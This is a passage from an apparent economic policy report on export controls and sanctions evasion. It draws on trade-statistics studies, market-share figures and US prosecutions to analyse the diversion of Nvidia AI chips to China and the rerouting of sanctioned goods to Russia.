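| 90% | 19 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 367 | 2.5 |

If the American share of a country's imported finance fell from 90% to 80%, the damage from a cutoff would fall by more than half. The new supplier wouldn't gain the power that the United States loses, since a 10% share gives it little to threaten with. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could become a good deal more secure by diversifying a few critical inputs, without decoupling their economies more broadly.

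Evasion itself is missing from this model. A bank either accepts the American terms and keeps to them, or refuses and loses access. A smuggler does neither, since he keeps the access and breaks the terms. Adding that option is simple enough. If the chance of discovery is p, and discovery means losing access, a firm obeys only when

T ≤ p(V − V°).

With a gap of 60 and a 10% chance of discovery, firms will obey demands that cost them less than 6 and cheat on the rest. A hegemon with enormous nominal power may therefore have very little control over conduct it can't see. This is the best formal case for the equilibrium claim, but it also shows that the claim depends as much on poor detection as on the cost of decoupling.

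The model fits Malaysia and Singapore better than it fits China. Those two countries can keep buying American chips if they accept American conditions. Washington does not allow China to buy the B300 under any conditions, so Beijing has nothing to lose by refusing and a strong reason to improve its own supply.

### Threatening firms or their governments

A hegemon that wants third countries to cooperate can threaten their companies or their governments. To keep advanced chipmaking machines from China, for instance, the United States could press the Dutch manufacturer ASML directly or press the Dutch government to restrict ASML's exports. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, work out when each is better.

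Suppose that companies in one industry earn 100 from a Chinese technology when all of them use it, but would earn only 40 if some of the others stopped, because the technology works better with more users. They also earn 50 from American inputs. If the United States threatens the companies one by one, each expects the others to give in, compares 50 with 40, and drops the Chinese technology. Their government decides for the whole industry, so it can preserve the full 100 by refusing. If the rest of its economy earns only 20 from American inputs, refusing would lose the country 70 in total. The government will therefore agree to no more than a partial reduction in the use of the technology, and the United States should threaten the companies instead.

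Now suppose the industry earns just 10 from American inputs while the rest of the economy earns 120. The companies have little to lose, so they will keep most of the Chinese technology. But their government stands to lose 130, so it will make them give it up. A hegemon that objects strongly enough to the technology should therefore threaten the government, even though it gives up payments it could have extracted from the rest of the economy. Clayton and colleagues call this "slack sharing", since power over one industry makes up for a lack of power over another. A hegemon has more reason to threaten firms when the technology depends more on having many users, and more reason to threaten governments when the technology does the hegemon more harm.

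Like the industry in the first example, a cloud company whose whole business runs on Nvidia servers should respond directly to the threat of losing future supplies. A shell company that resells one shipment and closes has no future supplies to lose, though the government of the country where it registered may have a great deal to lose. In November 2026, BIS put some pressure on both companies and countries when it restricted data centers that serve Chinese companies and added licence requirements for five countries.

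The paper identifies what makes the hegemon choose one target over the other, but not the right proportions for combining them, because the model lets the hegemon choose only one. It also assumes that a government stays passive while the hegemon threatens its companies. Malaysia might instead protect its data centers or help them find other suppliers.

### Evading, replacing and bargaining

A state or company that faces a control can evade it, replace the controlled good, or bargain for legal access. Evasion is quick because it needs little more than a willing intermediary, but every shipment carries the risk again. Replacement takes years and a lot of capital, after which each additional chip becomes cheaper. Replacement also includes learning to do the same work with less computing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek,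 a Chinese laboratory that released a competitive model cheaply by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. Bargaining requires a concession to the other side, and the agreement lasts only as long as the other side keeps its word.

One would therefore expect evasion to come early and replacement to overtake it. Figures from the market research firm IDC suggest this pattern. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to the agency's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). IDC put Nvidia's share at 55% in 2025, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* reports. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share was 34% and Huawei's was 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*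 (2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's share of AI chips shipped in China | 55% | 34% (January to June) |
| Nvidia's shipments in China | 2.2 million | 678,000 (January to June) |
| Huawei's shipments in China, January to June | just over 300,000 | 572,000 |
| Huawei's production, full year (Epoch AI) | 800,000 | 1.5 million (forecast) |

Nvidia's shipments in the first half of 2026 were 44% lower than a year earlier, a fall of about 530,000 chips. Huawei's rose by about 270,000 at most, so it replaced roughly half of the missing units, and less of the missing computing power if its chips were weaker than the ones they replaced. Nobody outside IDC can check whether they were weaker. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, notes that IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's share, or whether it had counted the B200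 and B300, which US rules bar from China. If IDC did count them, part of Nvidia's remaining 34% market share comes from evasion.

The formula for power treats a low share as a sign that buyers have found something else they like, but Nvidia's share fell partly because two governments blocked its sales. Putting these shares into the formula would therefore exaggerate how close China is to escaping. China looks further behind in worldwide production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (the 2022 generation), less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

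Some of the replacement also depends on evasion further up the supply chain. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory beside the processor, and Chinese factories make very little of it. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Stopping the memory smuggling would slow replacement, but it would probably also increase demand for smuggled Nvidia chips.

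Bargaining has brought China some results. David Feith, a former US national security official now at the Hudson Institute, told the Senate in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that the administration shelved the 2025 rule on affiliates of listed companies after Beijing threatened retaliation. He also said that, as of April 2026, China had received none of the H200 chips that Washington had decided to license. US licensing terms were restrictive, but Beijing may have been the larger obstacle. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) reports that Chinese companies need approval to import even the Nvidia chips that US rules allow.

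This looks a lot like the ban in the model of Clayton and colleagues, in which a government keeps out the hegemon's product so that a domestic one can grow. Feith suggests less flattering explanations, that some officials may be holding out for better chips or that Chinese companies already have them through smuggling and remote access. Either way, Chinese laboratories and the Chinese government want different things. A laboratory that needs Nvidia chips may now have to get around both governments' restrictions, and an American licence removes only the American ones.

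### Whether controls speed up substitution

Critics argue that the controls created the competitor they were meant to hold back. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, concludes that their "principal effect" was to speed up China's adoption of its own equipment and products. Chinese officials reportedly told companies to buy domestic devices even where foreign ones were better. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, from Tech Policy Press, puts more weight on uncertainty. No company wants to build a billion-dollar business on a component that the next administration may forbid, so many Chinese firms have invested in alternatives they control.

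Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail without facing comparable American controls. Its drive for self-reliance in chips also began before the restrictions. He argues that China is struggling at the frontier because the controls deny it tools, know-how and scale, and that loosening them would only help it advance.

Neither side's favourite evidence settles much. The solar and battery industries show that China can build an industry without American controls, but not whether controls would have made it build faster. Nvidia's falling market share is equally weak evidence for the critics, because a ban on a product reduces its share even if local firms make no more chips.

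Chinese executives also disagree, largely according to whether they make chips or buy them. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his earlier worries about domestic production had eased. According to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, he said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards self-sufficiency of over 70%. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, which buy chips, have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. Ren had good reason to sound confident in front of Xi, and the buyers may be hoping that their complaints will lead China to loosen its import rules. But both could easily be telling the truth, because Huawei can sell every chip it makes and still not meet its customers' demand.

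Controls on finished chips affect Huawei differently from controls on the means of making them. Keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to compete for, while restricting chipmaking machines and memory limits how many of those customers it can serve. The critics are mostly right about demand, and Feith is mostly right about supply. According to Epoch AI's figures, supply is Huawei's main constraint at present, so the two kinds of controls together have so far left China with less computing power and a much stronger motive to invest.

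That motive may outlast the controls. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China’s local production push* (2026) predicts that the return of H200 sales will make little difference to China's plans. China's government has seen Washington close, open and close the market again, and has learned to treat access as temporary even when sales are licensed.

### Other explanations for evasion

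A simpler explanation for evasion is that the United States has not tried very hard to prevent it. Feith points out that additions to the Entity List in 2026 were on course to be the fewest in a decade, even as evidence of smuggling mounted. He also describes a gap that officials seem to have created by accident. The AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed the earlier restrictions on Chinese companies abroad, so when BIS stopped enforcing it in May 2025, Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy Nvidia's newest servers for months. Careless rule-making explains those purchases without any theory of equilibrium, so they don't prove that controls can't work.

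Inconsistent policy also lowers the value of a licence, because the next reversal may cancel it. This makes smuggling and domestic chips more attractive than bargaining. Chatham House adds that allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan can't plan around a position that keeps changing.

Exporters' profit motive isn't really a rival explanation, since the equilibrium claim already assumes it. It would become one if the main pressure came from sellers seeking revenue rather than from Chinese buyers who lacked alternatives. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. The scrutiny doesn't prove wrongdoing, and the resignation reveals little about how chips reached China, but the case shows why investigators look at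 suppliers as well as smugglers.

Corruption is harder to separate from the other factors because a bribe to a customs officer adds to the cost of the route, as freight does, but also lowers the chance of getting caught. Where bribes are cheap, evasion can be widespread even if the markup is modest. Removing a few corrupt officials might then reduce evasion more than any change in trade policy.

### How an equilibrium can move

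Evasion is not inevitable, because the equilibrium depends on the rules and on how well officials enforce them, and some situations have more than one equilibrium. Suppose investigators can examine 50 deals a year. If traders make 1,000 deals, each has a 5% chance of being investigated; if they make 200, the chance is 25%. The reseller in the earlier example stops when the risk passes about 11.4%, which corresponds to roughly 440 deals. More traders join when the number of deals is above that level, because the risk to each is lower. When the number is below it, traders leave, and each departure raises the risk for those who remain.

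A temporary effort can therefore have a lasting effect. With 150 investigations against 1,000 deals, the risk of investigation is 15%, so traders begin to leave. Once fewer than 440 deals remain, the original 50 investigations are enough. The effect may not last, however, if the markup rises far enough to draw traders back. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a small campaign might accomplish nothing while one three times as large succeeds.

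Rules can also make compliance easier. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule exempts many buyers with American headquarters or parents from the new licence requirement in the five countries, if the exporter reports the transaction. So Malaysia can keep much of its data center industry without tolerating diversion if it accepts American owners.

Whether traders adjust depends on whether they think the rule will last. BIS issued it the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi during what Tang calls a fragile trade truce. A smuggler who expects the two presidents to bargain the rule away has good reason to keep his warehouse and contacts.

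### Predictions that would tell the explanations apart

All of these explanations predict some smuggling, so finding it doesn't favor one over another. They differ on where it should occur and what should stop it.

| Explanation | What one should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of decoupling | Closing a route raises the markup in China and moves trade elsewhere | Deliveries fall after appeals that changed nobody's costs |
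| Thin enforcement | Deliveries fall as investigators are added, with little movement to other routes | Deliveries hold up at a higher price despite many more investigators |
| Corruption | Diversion varies between ports with similar traffic, and drops when certain officials leave | Diversion follows the markup wherever officials work |
| Inconsistent policy | Purchases by Chinese subsidiaries abroad jump after May 2025 and drop after BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 | Purchases stay level across both dates |

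The November rule is a good natural experiment. BIS filed it on 16 November 2026 and it took effect on the 19th, so traders had little time to stock up. If the cost of decoupling drives the trade, imports of AI servers should fall in the five listed countries and rise in unlisted neighbours by more than those neighbours' own data center construction can explain. A fall in the five with no rise elsewhere would suggest that weak rules had been most of the problem.

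The markup on smuggled Nvidia chips should also depend on what companies use them for. As Huawei's chips improve for inference, the markup should shrink first on chips used mainly for inference, while the markup on the best training chips holds. Lax enforcement would not explain this difference.

Huawei's output in 2027, once it has used up its foreign memory, will help settle the dispute over substitution. If output keeps doubling on Chinese memory alone, the critics will have been right that the controls bought little time. If it stalls near 1% of Nvidia's, Feith's case becomes much stronger. Changes in Beijing's import approval rules would also suggest why it has them. If it is only protecting a young industry, it should relax the rules as Huawei becomes competitive, whatever Washington does. If it fears a cutoff, it should keep them until it believes an American promise not to impose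 one.

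## What trade statistics show about rerouting

Customs officers usually record a legal shipment twice, when it leaves one country and when it enters the next. Economists who look for rerouting compare the two records, which they call mirror data. The importer's figure is normally a little higher, because it includes freight and insurance and because officials who collect duty watch imports more closely than exports. If German customs report $100 million of machine parts leaving for Armenia, Armenian customs might report $104 million arriving. If Armenia reports only $30 million, most of the parts probably went somewhere else. Mirror data are especially useful for Russia, which stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so outsiders now mostly have to work out its imports from its partners' exports.

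The other sign of rerouting is a jump in exports of a product to a third country that bought little of it before a control closed direct trade. Demand there could have grown for reasons other than rerouting, so the better studies compare restricted goods with unrestricted ones going to the same country in the same months, since a general boom would raise both. This analysis depends on the Harmonized System, an international classification that gives each kind of good a six-digit code.

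### Chinese tariffs and the Hong Kong detour

The best-known early study, *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, 2007), examines why more than a fifth of exports to mainland China went through Hong Kong. During the study period, 1996 to 2001, China charged the same tariff whether or not goods came through Hong Kong, so the detour had no legal tax advantage. It could still save money if Hong Kong middlemen knew how to get goods through Chinese customs without paying the full duty. In 1997, the US agriculture department reported that bringing in a container of fruit through "unofficial channels" cost $4,000 to $6,000, usually much less than the official route.

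Their trader makes much the same calculation as the reseller of smuggled chips. By evading a tariff of τ on goods worth V, he saves τV. Evasion costs him a fixed sum C, a fraction γ of the duty he saves, and a further amount η that differs from trader to trader. He evades if

η ≤ (1 − γ)τV − C.

A higher tariff increases the gain from rerouting, so more traders should do it. To test this, Fisman and colleagues calculated the share of each product's exports to China that went through Hong Kong and compared it with the product's tariff. They used the records of 29 exporting countries and Hong Kong's re-export figures.

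In the main estimate, each extra percentage point of tariff was associated with a 0.29-point increase in the share of trade passing through Hong Kong. Raising a tariff from zero to the average of about 19% would therefore add 5.5 points, roughly a quarter of all the trade routed that way. Two stricter tests used only changes in each product's tariff and share, which removes any lasting differences between products. They gave estimates of 0.11 and 0.17, at which evasion would explain only about a tenth and a seventh of the trade through Hong Kong, respectively.

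The most convincing evidence that traders sent goods through Hong Kong to avoid tariffs comes from industries where most importers were legally exempt. In those industries, tariff rates were unrelated to the share of goods sent through Hong Kong, even though middlemen who sorted goods and found buyers would have been just as useful there. But even by the highest estimate, tariffs accounted for only about a quarter of the trade through Hong Kong, so an inspector who treated every container from there as suspect would usually have been wrong.

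### Goods that vanish on the way to Central Asia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned exports to Russia under thousands of product codes. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, examined the route through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia and can send goods there with few checks. They compared sanctioned goods with other goods, the months before sanctions with the months after, and these three countries with the rest of the world. EU and UK exports of sanctioned goods to Russia fell about 80% more steeply than other exports to Russia, while exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours grew an extra 30%.

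Russian emigrants were also arriving in the region and buying goods, but Georgia, which lies outside the customs union, received them too and showed no such pattern. Brookings, a Washington think tank, likewise judged the boom in exports to the region far too large for local demand to explain, though it called the evidence circumstantial.

Many of the goods never reached their declared destination. Armenia and Kyrgyzstan used to record between 89% and 110% of the vehicle parts that EU countries and the UK reported sending them, but in 2022 they recorded 30%. For one group of engine parts, the figure fell from 95% to 17%. Trucks crossing Russia most likely unloaded there. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) tracks this trade to the end of 2023 and finds more than $2 billion missing each year, around half of the abnormal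 exports to the three countries studied. The EU banned the transit of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) through Russia in February 2023, and the missing trade in them then declined somewhat relative to other goods.

The whole corridor replaced less than 10% of the direct exports that Russia had lost. From March to December 2022, the EU, the UK and the US sent an extra $4.3 billion of sanctioned goods to the three countries. The share replaced varied widely by product. Under more than 230 product codes, over half of the lost trade reappeared on this route. Under one code for computers, EU and UK exports to the three countries rose from $28 million to $143 million, an increase more than twice the $49 million fall in exports to Russia. Computers, like AI chips, are valuable for their weight and easy to resell.

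The extra trade from Western economies was small by EU standards, but it was equivalent to 8% to 11% of GDP in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan. With the additional goods from China and Türkiye, it reached as much as 90% of GDP in Kyrgyzstan. Most of that is the value of the goods, which the intermediary doesn't keep, but a poor country's government would find even a modest commission hard to give up.

### How much of the lost trade came back

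*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses the best data on rerouting. Its Russian customs records, which run to December 2023, show rerouting directly because they list both the country that shipped each consignment and the country where the goods were made. Most other studies have to infer rerouting, for example by assuming that an intermediary doesn't make the product itself.

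Russia's imports of banned products from the countries that had banned them fell by an average of 55% relative to other trade, and by 72% by the end of 2023. Its imports of the same products from countries on friendlier terms with it, such as China and Türkiye, rose by 138% from a much smaller base. Almost all of the increase was rerouting: the friendly countries passed on goods made elsewhere, about two thirds of which came from the countries that had imposed the bans. Up to 2023, factories in the friendly countries had therefore replaced little of what Russia lost.

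Russia's imports of sanctioned products from all sources fell by 27%, and Egorov and colleagues conclude that rerouting offset about half of the loss. That estimate is rough, because the 55% fall in banned shipments and the 27% fall in imports from all sources have different bases. The bans covered 36% of Russia's prewar imports by value, but products that at least one country banned made up more than 80%. The banned shipments were therefore at most 45% of the trade in those products, and losing 55% of them would cut the total by up to about 25% even without rerouting. This calculation doesn't refute the paper's estimates, because they come from regressions on the logarithm of each product's trade, which don't add up to dollar totals. It does mean that "half" is too rough to use in further calculations.

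The offset appears smaller in dollar terms. Russia's monthly imports from the sanctioning countries fell from around $15 billion to just over $5 billion and then kept declining, while its monthly imports from all other countries eventually rose from about $12 billion to $15 billion. That increase made up for less than a third of the loss. These totals include goods that were never banned, and some Western companies left Russia though the law did not require it.

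*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a quarterly report from the Kyiv School of Economics' research institute, follows 50 types of component and machine that Russia needs for weapons. *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) counts how many products other countries fully replaced.

| Study | Goods | Direct trade lost | What came back |
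|---|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin and colleagues | Sanctioned goods from the EU, UK and US, March to December 2022 | More than $43 billion (implied) | Less than 10% through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan |
| Egorov and colleagues | Sanctioned products from all sources, to the end of 2023 | 55% | About half, leaving the total 27% lower |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | War-critical components and machines | Nearly all | Total imports down by more than half for an extended period |
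| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Sanctioned and strategic products | A significant decline | Full replacement of a third of sanctioned products and two thirds of strategic ones |

The last two rows seem to conflict, perhaps partly because they use different lists of goods and partly because Emlinger and Lefebvre count a cheap product as heavily as an expensive one. Russia could replace most items on a list and still lose most of the value if the few it could not replace were expensive.

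China now supplies about 75% of the war-critical goods, up from 25–30% before the war. For processors, however, Hong Kong rather than mainland China took over the lost trade. Risinger and Hilgenstock think this could mean that Western companies still make most of the chips.

Unrecorded smuggling does not seem to have filled the remaining gap, because losing the banned imports hurt Russian companies. Egorov and colleagues find that companies that had relied on those imports lost 14% of their revenue relative to others, and those in science and technology lost about 20%.

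### What Russia pays for the detour

The price of goods that do get through is another measure of a control's effect. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026) reports a Bank of Finland study in which Chinese prices for export-controlled goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods going to other countries. (Fortune (2025) describes the 9% differently, as the increase in other countries' export prices.) The value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% over the period while the quantity fell by 13%, so the price doubled:

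1.76 / 0.87 ≈ 2.02.

Anyone looking only at the dollar figures would have seen a booming trade, when in fact Russia was getting fewer bearings.

Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate the monthly premium Russia pays for war-critical goods. In 2025 Russia paid China about 300% more than China's other customers did. But across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50% above the world price for most of the war. The China figure is higher partly because China's other customers pay relatively little. The comparison with world prices is probably the better guide to what the controls cost Russia, since without them Russia could have bought from anyone.

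Both figures also mix price with quality. A single customs code may cover both cheap bearings and precise ones. If Russian factories turned to China for the kind of part they used to buy from Germany, the average price would rise even if Chinese sellers charged every customer the same price for the same part. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, before most of the sanctions.

Other studies disagree about whether there is a premium. Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, find that prices of sanctioned goods increased, often drastically, even when the goods came from countries that had not imposed sanctions. Egorov and colleagues find no extra rise in the value per kilogram of sanctioned products, perhaps because Russian buyers switched to lower-quality or cheaper varieties. Emlinger and Lefebvre also find that Russia's new suppliers were cheaper, although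 Russia's import price index rose 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022. If buyers did switch to lower-quality goods, average prices understate how much the controls hurt them.

A fixed budget buys a third fewer parts at a 50% premium and three quarters fewer at a 300% premium. The chip reseller in the earlier example would need these markups to break even if its chance of loss were about 11% and 48%, respectively. But a Chinese factory that sells its own machine tools to Russia breaks no Chinese law and faces a risk of losing them far below 48%, so its high price looks more like market power. Chinese sellers used to charge Russia a modest premium for computer-controlled machine tools, but the premium rose to nearly 300% once Russia had few alternatives. These tools are the only group of war-critical goods that Russia now imports in greater quantity than before the invasion.

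China's premium grew along with its share of the trade, as Elsayyad and Konrad's model predicts for the last remaining tax haven. The higher prices also give China, the country best placed to stop the trade, more reason to let it continue.

### The threat against foreign banks

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which threatened foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. The US Treasury could penalise a bank for a significant transaction whether it had acted "knowingly or unknowingly" (Akin Gump, *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions*, 2024). The bank could lose its correspondent accounts, which are the accounts at American banks that foreign banks use to make dollar payments (National Law Review, *New Russia Sanctions Intensify Pressure on Banks Worldwide*, 2023). Tandon reports that the aim was to put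 pressure on Moscow as its trade shifted from the West to China (*U.S. Starts Targeting Banks That Help Russian War in Ukraine*, 2023).

There was good reason to expect that rerouting could be disrupted through banks. In their later study, Chupilkin and colleagues found much less rerouting in products whose sellers usually depend on trade finance, such as bank guarantees of payment. Banks also have far more lawful business to lose than a parts dealer does.

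The order is less useful as a natural experiment than its precise date suggests. It threatened every foreign bank at once, leaving no obvious comparison group, and the records that Egorov and colleagues use end in the month it appeared. The most revealing evidence comes from a country that received a separate warning. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, the report's first edition, describe how India began sending Russia electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras from the war-critical list:

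| Period | India's monthly exports of these goods to Russia |
|---|---|
| 2023, average month | $1–10 million |
| June 2024 | $69 million |
| August 2024 | $137 million |
| September 2024 | $7 million |

The trade grew rapidly after the order, so the general threat had not deterred it. In July 2024 the US deputy treasury secretary reportedly wrote to the Indian banks' association, warning of consequences for banks that financed such shipments. Exports peaked the next month, perhaps because dealers were completing existing orders, and then fell by 95%. Risinger and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the threat of sanctions, and to a lesser extent to efforts by India and Russia to balance their trade. Monthly figures for a narrow group of goods can swing for many reasons, but a fall this steep so soon after the letter is unlikely to be chance.

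Risinger and colleagues also report that similar warnings in Central Asia were followed by changes in behaviour. The size of the effect there is unknown because Kazakhstan's detailed figures stop in February 2024. Malaysia's exports of bearings, optical parts and similar goods to Russia peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and were below $1 million a month for most of 2025. The timing resembles India's, but Risinger and colleagues don't say what caused the fall.

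In China, the order had less visible effect on trade. Risinger and Hilgenstock looked for an immediate rise in the premium that Russia pays and found none. China kept its dominant share, and the premium reached its peak of about 300% only in 2025. Payments did become harder in general. *Law Messenger*, a bulletin from the Russian consultancy B1, describes growing media reports of foreign banks restricting settlements with Russian clients and cites the order as one reason. The trade data don't allow a clean estimate for Türkiye, because Western countries send it so many of these components for its own use that the re-exports can't be distinguished in the total.

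Comparing the months before and after December 2023 could also understate the effect of threats. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that Russia's trade in many goods fell months before bans on them took effect, and that trade also fell in a wide range of goods that were never banned. Some bankers may also have dropped Russian customers before Biden signed the December order.

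Companies' responses to sanctions depend on their ties to the sanctioning countries. *To Comply or Not to Comply* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses shipping records from neutral countries to compare companies operating there. Those with headquarters in a sanctioning country cut their sales of sanctioned products to Russia, whereas local companies increased theirs. Companies that sold more to the sanctioning countries were also more likely to comply, but those that bought more of their inputs from them tended to reroute those inputs to Russia. A threat to close the Western market should therefore deter rerouting by companies that sell there, while suppliers' terms of sale may matter more for companies that buy there.

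The Indian case shows that a credible threat can stop a new route within weeks, but not how long the effect lasts. The wider trade adapted mainly by staying with China. Some trade may also have returned to older routes. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia’s Wartime Trade*, which relays another report, describes a 2025 rise in some war-critical goods reaching Russia from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan.

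### Relabelled goods and relocated factories

After the United States began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, Vietnam bought more from China and sold more to the United States, which made it look like a "connector" between the two economies. National trade figures don't distinguish tariff evasion from the relocation that the tariffs encouraged. They rise when a trader in Haiphong puts Vietnamese labels on Chinese furniture, and also when a company moves its furniture factory to Vietnam and buys Chinese screws.

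VoxChina's *Exports in Disguise*, a summary of research on Vietnam, criticises earlier studies for relying on trade between pairs of countries, which offers only indirect evidence of rerouting. Suppose Vietnam imports $10 million more of a product from China and exports $10 million more of it to the United States. Based on national totals, up to $10 million could be counted as relabelled. But if company records show that the importers sold only $1 million to the United States and that other companies made the remaining $9 million in Vietnam, at most $1 million was relabelled, and even that might include goods that were really processed in Vietnam. Vietnam's trade with both countries was also growing before the tariffs, so part of the later growth would have happened without them.

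Relocation of production may be an acceptable or even intended result of a tariff. The distinction between relocation and rerouting matters less for a chip control, because a server assembled in Malaysia is as useful to a Chinese laboratory as one assembled in Taiwan. The control is meant to restrict who ends up using the server, and neither a label nor a certificate of origin identifies that user.

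### What customs records miss about AI chips

Customs codes describe a chip's general function but not its computing power. Code 854231, "processors and controllers", covers both washing machine chips and the most advanced AI processors. Many AI chips are also shipped inside servers, under the codes for computers. Price can help to distinguish AI hardware from ordinary goods. Epoch AI puts the price of a B300 at $40,000, so a server with eight of them must cost at least $320,000, far more than an office computer. Researchers could look for such prices where customs offices record the number of items, as they do for about three quarters of the war-critical trade by value. A smuggler can defeat this check by declaring a lower price or a different product.

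Small diversions are harder to detect in the trade statistics of a large hub. Rerouting through Kyrgyzstan was visible in its import figures because the country had so little demand of its own. If a country building large data centers imported $10 billion of servers a year and $300 million of them went on to China, that 3% would be indistinguishable from ordinary year-to-year variation. Risinger and colleagues have the same difficulty with China, which buys so many of the West's war-critical components that nobody could detect re-exports to Russia in the totals. Much of the trade through a hub is also lawful, and customs statistics don't record whether a re-export had an American licence.

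Gaps in reporting make rerouting even harder to measure. Bruegel's *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022, updated February 2026) draws on data from 38 countries that accounted for 80% of Russia's trade. The sources behind the Kyiv reports cover 97% to 98% but leave out the United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of Russia's war-critical imports in 2023. Goods that cross a border with no declaration or a false one don't appear under the right code anywhere.

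Remote access leaves no customs record. If a Chinese laboratory rents servers in Johor, trade statistics show only the lawful import of the servers into Malaysia, which looks the same as an import for a Malaysian bank. A switch from smuggling to renting would therefore look like a fall in diversion in the statistics.

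## What court cases and volume estimates show about AI chips

Criminal investigators can find shipments that trade statistics don't reveal, because they can compare a company's export papers with its bank records. In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China without licences. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, their company opened shortly after the Commerce Department began to require licences for such chips. It made at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, which paid it nothing. Firms in Hong Kong and mainland China paid instead, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024. Investigators found messages on the defendants' phones about shipping chips through Malaysia to get around US law.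 Bloomberg Government's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025) reports that the shipments included Nvidia's H100.

### The main American cases

Prosecutors had announced at least five more cases by October 2026. The firmest evidence comes from Houston, where Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. The US Department of Justice announced the pleas in December 2025 in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, with the help of more than $50 million wired from China. The authorities seized over $50 million in chips and cash and charged two other men, one of whom ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing technology company.

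The largest case involves people tied to the American server maker Supermicro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming it would use them itself. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan, then to Southeast Asia and on to China. At least $510 million worth reached China from shipments between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Those shipments may have been rushed because the AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirements were due to start on 15 May.

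Prosecutors say the deception targeted Supermicro's compliance staff, and the company notes in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is not a defendant.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors connected this case to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a new indictment adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen, and alleges that the defendants sent servers to China for Megaspeed and other customers. The equipment reportedly included H200s and the newer, faster B200. Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) calls Shao a Megaspeed executive, while The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) describes him as a chief executive who worked with the company. The indictment includes a photograph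 of Shao and Liaw visiting a US manufacturer's California office in about January 2025. The photograph suggests that the two men knew each other before the spring shipments, though it doesn't prove a crime.

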